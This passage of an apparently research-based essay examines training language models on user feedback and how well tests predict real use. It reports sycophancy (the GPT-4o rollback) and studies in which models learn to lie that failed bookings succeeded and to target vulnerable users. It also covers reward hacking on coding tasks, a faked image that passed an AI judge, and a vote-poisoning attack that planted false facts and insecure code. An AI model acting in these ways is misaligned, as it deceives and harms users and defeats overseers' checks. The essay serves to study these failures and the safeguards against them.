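| Method and test | Before training | Trained without users' judgements | Trained with users' judgements |
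|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites, on requests from WildChat users | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Persona-based rewards, on requests from WildChat users | 32.5% | 47.9% | 51.3% |
| Persona-based rewards, on AlpacaEval | 20.9% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| WILDREWARD, average of six tests | 58.1% | 60.4% | 62.6% |

A reward model with no information about the individual users achieved almost all of the rise from 20.9% to 77.9% on AlpacaEval. Information about users helped more on requests from WildChat users, where a judge model took each person's tastes into account, but the users' feedback still accounts for only about 3 to 6 points of a gain of nearly 20. The comparison runs used real people's requests, so deployment still supplied the problems, but the users' judgements added little.

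The last row compares WILDREWARD with ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained on conventional preference data. WILDREWARD gave roughly twice the improvement. This is better evidence for users' judgements, since it suggests that ordinary complaints can replace purpose-made comparisons of answers, at least for a small model. The results also support Cursor's preference for fresh data. The gain of 4.5 points came from scoring answers that the model wrote during training, but when Peng and colleagues scored answers written beforehand, the average rose by only half a point.

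Neither project could rely on raw user complaints alone. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that an existing reward model scored below the original, and also filtered for overall quality. Without these filters, the gain on WildChat users' requests shrank by about 90%. Peng and colleagues found that users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. They corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the dataset. Without this correction, the smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A developer therefore needs some independent standard for judging answers before it can learn from user feedback.

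Both papers also found that, for the same amount of data, feedback from more people worked better. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10 who had each contributed many conversations. This is evidence against relying on a handful of testers or a lab's own staff to teach a model what people in general want. But it doesn't show that a lab needs millions of customers, since all of these conversations came from a public dataset.

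### Silence is not disapproval

Most users say nothing about an answer, so developers also look at actions such as copying it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain why these are easy to misread. They describe the observed signal as a product,

*Y* = *Y*\* × *T*,

where *Y*\* is 1 if the user liked the answer, *T* is 1 if the user is inclined to act on liking it, and *Y* is 1 only if both are. A copied answer is therefore one that somebody liked, but an uncopied answer could be good or bad.

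Suppose users like 60% of a model's answers and copy 5% of the ones they like. Then only 3% of all answers are copied. A developer who treats the other 97% as failures will be wrong about most of them, because users liked 57 out of every 97. That is 59%, compared with 60% for all answers, so the developer learns almost nothing from the fact that a user didn't copy an answer.

The 5% varies with the kind of answer. People often copy a factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a friendly chat, even if they enjoyed it. If the 5% were the same everywhere, the developer could still rank answers correctly, because every rate would shrink in the same proportion. But if users liked 60% of both kinds, and copied 50% of the factual answers they liked and 1% of the chats they liked, the signal would appear on 30% of factual answers and 0.6% of chats. A reward model trained on copying would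 then score the factual answers fifty times higher.

Wang and colleagues' correction, ImplicitRM, trains two estimators together. One predicts the chance *p* that the user liked an answer, and the other predicts the chance *t* that a user would act on liking it. For each uncopied answer, the method calculates the probability that the user liked it anyway,

*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*).

With *p* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.05, this gives the 59% above. With *t* at 0.5, as for the factual answers, it gives 43%, because not copying an answer is stronger evidence that it is bad when users copy good answers more often. The method then trains the first estimator as if each uncopied answer were partly good and partly bad in those proportions, updates the second in the same way, and repeats.

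In tests on three datasets, the corrected reward model explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in people's true ratings, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for a model that treated silence as disapproval. The improvement over the best existing corrections, which reached 28%, 48% and 75%, was modest. The tests simulated silence by hiding most of the positive ratings in datasets of explicit ratings, according to a rule. This allowed the results to be checked against the true ratings, but real users' silence may not follow such a rule.

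The paper proves that the correction removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are right, which is a demanding condition. The 3% copy rate could come from users who like 60% of answers and copy 5% of those, or from users who like 30% and copy 10%. A developer can't distinguish these cases from copying data alone and would probably have to ask some users directly. The method also assumes that a positive action always means approval, but an engineer might keep the agent's repair only because a deadline is near.

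*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the uncorrected approach on live traffic at Meta. It trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would get a Love reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to an answer, and counted the absence of one as a negative. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, but the predictions were still good enough to be useful. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

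The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving hearts no weight in the first, moderate weight in the second and strong weight in the third. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million messages, the moderate version 9.7% more and the strong version 28% more. Even with so much traffic, the 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from below 1% to nearly 19%, which suggests that a company needs many users to detect a small improvement in a rare signal.

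The main visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual companionship. The helpfulness reward model's score, which reflects the views of trained raters, fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the strong one. The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. In the strong version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished.

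Wang and colleagues' product helps explain the goodbyes. In Meta's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and Han and colleagues note that people tend to use hearts to close a conversation. A farewell probably comes when people are inclined to react, so it raises *T* without the answer being any better. The reward model couldn't separate this effect from answer quality, and it was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Optimising for approval can do more serious damage, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

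### Better conduct or new abilities?

The results from live traffic all concern how the models behave. Tab interrupts less, Meta's chatbot is more cheerful, and Composer is faster and annoys users slightly less often. The increase in edits that stay in users' code could partly reflect better programming, but it could also come from more cautious edits or a better understanding of what users meant. None of the three experiments tested whether the model could now complete a kind of task it couldn't before. An A/B test on everyday requests isn't well suited to measuring this, because the model can probably already handle most of them.

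Some of the benchmark results look more like gains in ability. After training with WILDREWARD, Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 83.6% to 87.9%. But training with ArmoRM raised it to 86.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on users' feedback. In both cases, the reward model chose among eight answers that Llama had written. This kind of training can make a model more reliable at problems it sometimes gets right, but the model has little to learn from if all eight answers are wrong.

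Jin and colleagues report a larger gain in reasoning. The average score on four tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, and the score on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 26.3% to 33.1%, although the model was trained only on mathematics. However, the feedback came from simulated users, because the researchers could find no public record of real people helping a model through hard problems. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, and turned the marks into comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The result shows that pointing out a mistake can improve reasoning even if nobody supplies the correct answer, but not that real users would point to the right step. The shop's engineer, for example, knows that people are paying twice but may not know which line of the repair is wrong.

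Cursor's choices fit this division. When Composer began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder tasks to increase its ability, rather than relying on more user reactions. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous model. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it until the tests pass again. Composer found hacks for these tasks too, in one case recovering part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. But Cursor could make the tasks as hard as it liked, while customers mostly bring the problems they have.

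Users' sessions can also give a model examples to learn from, rather than judgments of its output. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how developers work and how agents interact with code and tools. A model could learn methods it lacks from such records. If the agent failed to stop the double charging and the engineer then found the fault by replaying a day's payments, the log would contain the whole procedure, while a rejected edit would record only the agent's failure. Grok 4.5 was also trained on research papers and scientific problems and with a great deal of RL, so we can't tell from its overall performance how much the users' sessions contributed. But if models do learn new abilities from deployment, records of people solving problems that the model couldn't are a more likely source than hearts or kept edits.

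## How training on user approval goes wrong

A heart or a thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer when they read it, but not whether the answer was true or whether acting on it did them any good. Training on such ratings may therefore make a model sycophantic, meaning it flatters people and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

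### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory of past chats and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

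A small extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the online shop's engineer proposes a bad fix for the double charging and asks the model to assess it. An honest answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is the main reward plus *w* times approval, the honest answer scores higher overall only when *w* is below 0.25. A developer who raised *w* from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore reverse the model's behaviour on this question.

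OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The update generally did well in offline tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the positive test results over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

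The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

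OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May blames the combination of changes and calls this an early assessment. Neither describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so we don't know how much of the damage that reward caused. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is "risky". OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

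The episode is better evidence about testing. If a developer rewards a model for thumbs-up during training and then counts thumbs-up in the A/B test, answers that win approval through flattery will score well in both. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and giving hands-on testing more weight. It also said that behaviour problems could block a release even when A/B results looked good, and that volunteers would sometimes try a model before its release. Both accounts appeared within days of the withdrawal, too early to show whether these changes worked.

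### Why people approve of flattery

Experiments suggest that the users in OpenAI's A/B test were not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot sided with some participants and disagreed with the others. Compared with the others, the people it had sided with afterwards rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

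Across this experiment and two others, in which 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict, participants also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. People who had talked to the flattering chatbot were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

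Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions rather than their behavior. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval the other group received. In a separate test, 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This shows that the problem is widespread, but not that training on users' ratings caused it, because a model could also learn this behavior from paid raters or pretraining text.

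The results suggest that optimizing for longer-term outcomes may not fix the problem. If flattery makes people come back, a count of returning users will reward it too. Meta chose heart reactions for its experiment partly because they were associated with continued use. Han and colleagues found that when the share of answers a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI similarly promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

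Real users' ratings show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to search over 500,000 rated Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Examples include confirming a user's theory of persecution and scripting messages to a romantic partner word for word. Conversations with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare; in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

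The ratings also depended on whether users had noticed the harm. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the AI, but it was well below average when they had followed its advice against their own values and, in many cases, said they regretted doing so. This comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

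Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answer. The chosen answers contained about as much harmful deference as answers picked at random. The reward model was therefore better than the raw ratings, which seemed to favour such answers, but a developer would need some other reward to reduce harmful deference.

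### Learning whom to deceive

A model can also learn to treat users differently according to what wins each one's approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users and Llama-3-8B, a small open model. In each round, Llama talked to the users, another model decided whether they would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained Llama on the result.

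In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Those ratings reflected a real problem, but training on them penalized the model for reporting it honestly, so the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. When only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified the 2% from background information in their conversations, which hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the researchers removed the explicit hints.

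An A/B test would probably miss this. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and training raises their approval from 40% of answers to 90% while everyone else's stays at 70%. Overall approval rises from 69.4% to 70.4%, which looks like a modest success. Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity.

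This kind of targeting is a bigger problem with data from real use than with the paid ratings they would replace, because a model normally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't single out the lonely or gullible ones.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to find this weakness through training, but not how many people have it. The work from 2025 and 2026 makes it more plausible that real users would reward harmful answers, because real people approved of answers that misled them. None of it shows a commercial model learning to single out vulnerable users.

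Training can also fail when nobody is being manipulated. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model helped simulated shoppers and was trained each night on the attempts that the shoppers' reactions suggested had gone well. One shopper asked for loafers under $60, got nothing, thanked the model warmly and left. In three of five runs, the system mistook one to three polite exits like this for successes on the first night. Those runs collapsed and never recovered, and at least 96% of the attempts they learned from were failures.

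The other two runs scored 55 and 57 after two weeks, close to the average of 62 for models given the actual result of each attempt. Three misread closing messages wouldn't ruin a large developer's model. But if engineers routinely write "Thanks, I'll take it from here" when they give up on an agent, collecting more sessions will repeat the mistake.

### Skewed and hostile feedback

Even sincere feedback can leave out harms. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users, 84% of whom had submitted feedback at some point. Their feedback was mostly about the product's performance and seldom about harmful, biased or misleading answers, although OpenAI had asked for reports of risks and harms. A developer therefore can't infer from a lack of such complaints that harm is rare.

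The people who give feedback on a model are also people who chose to use it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) explores this with a simulation in which users and models each have a position on a political scale. The appeal of model *m* to user *i* is

−*α*|*x*ᵢ − *z*ₘ| + *ρ* (if the user chose it last time),

where *x*ᵢ is the user's position, *z*ₘ is the model's, *α* is how much political fit matters and *ρ* is the pull of habit. Each model then moves towards the average position of its own users, while another term pulls it back towards a neutral baseline. If one model starts slightly to the left, it attracts more left-leaning users, whose feedback moves it further left. Its developer might see nothing wrong in the ratings, because the users who disliked the change would have left.

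Hostile users are a separate problem. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user, with no access beyond prompts and votes, could change a small model's answers for everybody. Developers have often assumed that one person's dishonest votes would disappear among everyone else's. About 100 malicious examples were enough for a measurable effect. After these were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose a piece of false financial news over the truth 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% before the attack. The effect depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, not their share of the total.

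The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Most attempts to plant false facts failed, and even when half of 10,000 training examples were malicious, only 16% of answers repeated the falsehood. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant. With 200 malicious examples among 2,000, they appeared in 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks. The attack barely changed scores on a test of general knowledge, so a developer checking only for lost ability would miss it. Hillel and colleagues used open models with about 7 billion parameters and couldn't test the safeguards of commercial products. They also didn't test whether the attack works when malicious votes are diluted among millions of others, which is closer to what a large lab collects.

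### When users catch the cheating

The usual reply is that real users will expose cheating that a benchmark would miss. Cursor made this argument about its coding agent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that complaints can reveal faults a model misses, which gives the argument some support.

But whether users catch the cheating depends on what they know when they give feedback. If the agent says it has fixed the double charging and the engineer's next test payment goes through twice, the engineer will complain. If the engineer instead gives a thumbs-up based on the agent's confident explanation, the developer may already have trained on that rating by the time duplicate charges appear on customers' bank statements a week later.

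In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between early and late ratings by training chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see all of a product's features. One version learned from ratings given straight after the chat, and the other from ratings given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. A language model supplied both sets of ratings. The researchers then had 200 people use one of the two versions to choose products for a stated need, such as a television with 8K resolution.

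| Result for human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product met the need (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For buying a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. By this measure, shoppers would have been better off buying nothing than taking the first chatbot's advice. An A/B test of immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots, with the worse one slightly ahead.

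An immediate rating reflects the benefit a shopper expects, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by claiming that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. The claim doesn't change the television that arrives, so collecting the rating after the outcome removes the reward for the false claim. The purchases in the study were imaginary, and participants chose from fixed questions, so the gap may differ in a real shop.

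The GPT-4o case only partly fits this account. Within days, wide release revealed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. But the people in the A/B test were real users too, and they had liked the model. OpenAI says it was monitoring early use, internal signals and user feedback, but doesn't say which of them revealed the problem. Deployment was useful because it gave staff more evidence to interpret, while the average rating had been misleading.

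### Which safeguards have worked

Several of these experiments also tested a remedy.

| Safeguard | Measured effect | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Collect ratings after the outcome (Liang and colleagues) | Regret rate of 23% instead of 64% | Someone must observe or simulate the outcome |
| Give approval less weight (Han and colleagues) | Helpfulness score fell by 4% instead of 16% | Share of messages containing "bye" still rose from 0.72% to 2.0% |
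| Use another model to remove harmful conversations from training (Williams and colleagues) | Less harmful behaviour in some settings | Subtler manipulation in the booking setting |
| Mix in standard safety training (Williams and colleagues) | Little improvement in the therapy setting, even at 75% of the data | Better scores on safety tests, despite the continuing harm |
| Dilute hostile votes with ordinary ones (Hillel and colleagues) | Little protection at 100 ordinary examples for each hostile one | Untested at the scale of a large product |

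In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter removed the lies it could detect but left the incentive to hide the error. Safety training may do more harm than good if a developer relies on the improved test scores.

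Reducing the weight on approval is simple, and in Meta's experiment it avoided the repeated goodbyes, but it also gave up about two-thirds of the gain in hearts. Both versions trained for hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which a developer watching only for goodbyes would miss. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer is also helpful enough, but they didn't test this.

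Waiting for the outcome before collecting a rating has produced the best results so far. Liang and colleagues did this without deploying anything, because their simulation contained the true features of every product. For the double-charging bug, a developer could similarly replay a month of payments before accepting a rating of the repair. This would be much harder for advice about a quarrel with a friend, because nobody has a list of right answers and the consequences may take years to appear.

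## Whether tests can stand in for real use

Replaying a month of payments before accepting a repair is a test, and developers use tests to make most choices between versions of a model. A test produces results in hours without exposing customers to a bad version. A lab that could fully trust its tests would need much less deployment, but that trust depends on how well test scores predict what happens when people use the model for their own work.

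### What an automatic grader accepts

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, turns 500 real issues from open-source projects into tasks like the double-charging one and grades the patches with automatic tests. The nonprofit evaluator METR asked whether the people who run these projects would accept the patches that pass. In its study *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Nearly all of the patches had passed the automatic tests.

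Maintainers can disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the automatic tests. Reed's claim about graders and maintainers is based on this finding.

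Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't solve the problem. An agent might address the double-charging bug, for example, by making the shop refuse any second payment of the same amount on the same day. A test that retries a card would pass, but a customer couldn't buy the same lamp twice in one day.

The maintainers' objections went beyond finishing touches. METR also asked them how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their automatic scores.

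The study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, while human contributors normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, and METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so later models may have closed more of the gap. METR found weak evidence that automatic scores were rising faster than maintainers' scores, but the difference shrank and became statistically insignificant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

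Automatic graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the author of a pull request writes tests to check one particular change, and those tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for this fault in 27 issues from SWE-bench Verified and found it in one, but people had already screened that set for unfair tests. On an unscreened benchmark, a low score could partly reflect the grader's mistakes.

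A maintainer's decision is also an imperfect standard, since these four rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. Real use gives a developer judgements that matter more than a test result, but any one judgement can easily be wrong.

### When the test becomes the goal

METR's models had not necessarily trained for SWE-bench. Lambert reports that labs pay up to millions of dollars for data almost identical to published tests, which suggests a further reason for a gap between test scores and real use. Suppose a well-known test contains 100 payment bugs, and a vendor sells a lab 2,000 more in the same format, with similar code and the same kind of grader. No answers have leaked, so a search of the training data for copied questions finds nothing. The model gets better at payment bugs of this sort, but its score no longer shows how well it does software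 work in general, even though people read it that way.

Keeping the questions secret only partly helps. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, keeps the data for some of its tests private, including one on office work, to make them harder for labs to game. This prevents a model from memorising the answers. But a lab that knows the subject and format of a secret test can still buy similar tasks to train on.

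Another response is to change what earns a high score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists FrontierCode among the company's other tests. FrontierCode grades coding agents on whether a maintainer would merge their changes, using 132 private tasks from real open-source projects. A lab that trained towards this target would at least be rewarding code that people want to keep. But maintainers don't have time to make the many thousands of judgements that training requires, so the lab would need a reward model to imitate them, with the usual risk of reward hacking.

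### Tests built from people's work

Developers can also build tests from work that somebody needed done. When Cursor launched Composer in October 2025, it described CursorBench as a set of real requests that its own engineers and researchers had made to its agent, with solutions prepared by hand. The company said the benchmark scored whether the code worked and how well it followed the existing design of the code. Because the requests are internal, the test leaves out whatever Cursor's customers do that its engineers and researchers don't. It is also hard for outsiders to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes Cursor's president calling the new model one of the strongest the company had tried on CursorBench, but gives no score.

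*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, covers far more kinds of work. Its tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any files needed and the finished product. In one task, the technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker.

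Other experts in the same occupation score a model by comparing its work with the professional's, both unlabeled, and saying which is better. Each comparison takes over an hour, and the researchers did this for 220 of the tasks. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. A later summary of *GDPval* put the leading model at roughly 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

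Since then the most widely reported version has dropped the comparison with people. Artificial Analysis runs the public tasks itself and has models compete against each other for an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess in which the gap between two ratings implies how often the higher-rated side should win. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, just ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full on 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1856, differences well within the margin of error. The scale sets one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual chess formula, Opus 5.5 would beat it about 82% of the time,

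1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 0.82.

That is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't tell a hospital or a law firm how the winner compares with its staff.

The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from paid freelance work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork supplied the projects, and the researchers kept 240 of an initial 550. The projects include animations, architectural plans, 3D models and sound editing, and each has the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. Three reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the original paper, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By the summer of 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and models released since probably do better.

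Not all of that increase came from better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving the newer agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises the work until it passes review. The budget rose from $30 per project in the original tests to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The new setup is arguably closer to how a business would use an agent, but it makes the two results hard to compare.

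The same model can do very well on one of these tests and very badly on the other.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a professional needed | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | Reviewers think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

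GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both draw on real work and compare the model with a paid professional, but those features aren't enough to make a score a reliable forecast of usefulness. A developer who wanted to know whether its model could run the online shop could justify optimism or pessimism depending on which test it chose. The length of the projects doesn't explain the difference, because the Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as the time a person needed rises. The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval has a lot of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many freelance projects require an agent to operate graphical software and check how the result looks or sounds.

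Both tests also leave out some work that involves dealing with people. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on talking to others, proprietary software or much unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes work with direct client contact, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems that do better on both tests to be more useful in practice. But they argue that high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

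In the double-charging case, the agent would receive the payment logs, the code and the finance team's rule about refunds under GDPval's format. A new engineer at the shop would first have to find out that the rule existed. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a version of GDPval with less context, and the model did worse.

Both tests are expensive to score, and attempts to replace the human judges show why a lab can't easily use the tests as training signals. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% at which experts agreed with each other. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files as a client would, and set its strictness so that it matched human reviewers on four earlier models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.3% human reviewers gave it, and Opus 4.8 a rate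 of 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from human reviewers.

One GPT-5.5 project helps explain the error. The client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. The agent's 3D model was crude and malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at operating 3D software. The judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so a lab could use it to track progress. But if the lab rewarded a model for the judge's approval, it would also reward faked pictures like this one.

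The solution in this case was to hire reviewers who could operate the software. They found that the freelancers' clients would have rejected GPT-5.5's work on the bathroom, without anyone having to deploy the model to those clients.

### Replaying real conversations

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes a check of whether its scores predicted how clients later received the same model's work. OpenAI has done such a check, but for misbehaviour rather than ability. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people use it.

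They start with recent conversations between users and the model already in service, with identifying information removed. They pick a random user message, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. For example, the shop's engineer may have asked ChatGPT about the double charges, received some advice and written back, "It still happens when a card is retried." If they pick that message, they delete the old model's answer to it and the new model writes its own.

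Another model checks the new replies for faults nobody has seen before, and graders with fixed instructions count the known ones. A grader for false claims about tools, for example, checks whether the new model falsely claimed to have run a test. The share of replies with each fault is the forecast for real use. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

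The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, OpenAI's staff, programmers using the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so it mostly covers ordinary chat by people who let OpenAI use their data. For GPT-5.4 the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as help with violence, and dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background.

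They compared the forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual safety test, which consists of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison included only 13 cases in which the real rate of a fault changed by at least half between two models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). All 13 involved forbidden content, because the prompts don't cover the other faults. Three of the prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where the test had found no bad replies from any of the models and so couldn't show a change. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

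The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over three releases. But anyone who knew the old rates would also get a high correlation, because some faults are over a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for assuming the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

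The researchers used that assumption as one of their baselines. The simulation came closer to the truth than the baseline for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score across all 20 was no better. It did better on eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least half, which is encouraging because developers most need to know about large changes. But a developer can't tell in advance which faults' rates will change, so before a release it has to decide how far to trust the whole set of forecasts.

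Williams and colleagues registered their predictions and scoring method before looking at the results. They revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, having improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had seen how the model behaved in use. The forecasts they had filed before the release also failed to beat the no-change assumption.

### The calculator that looked like a search

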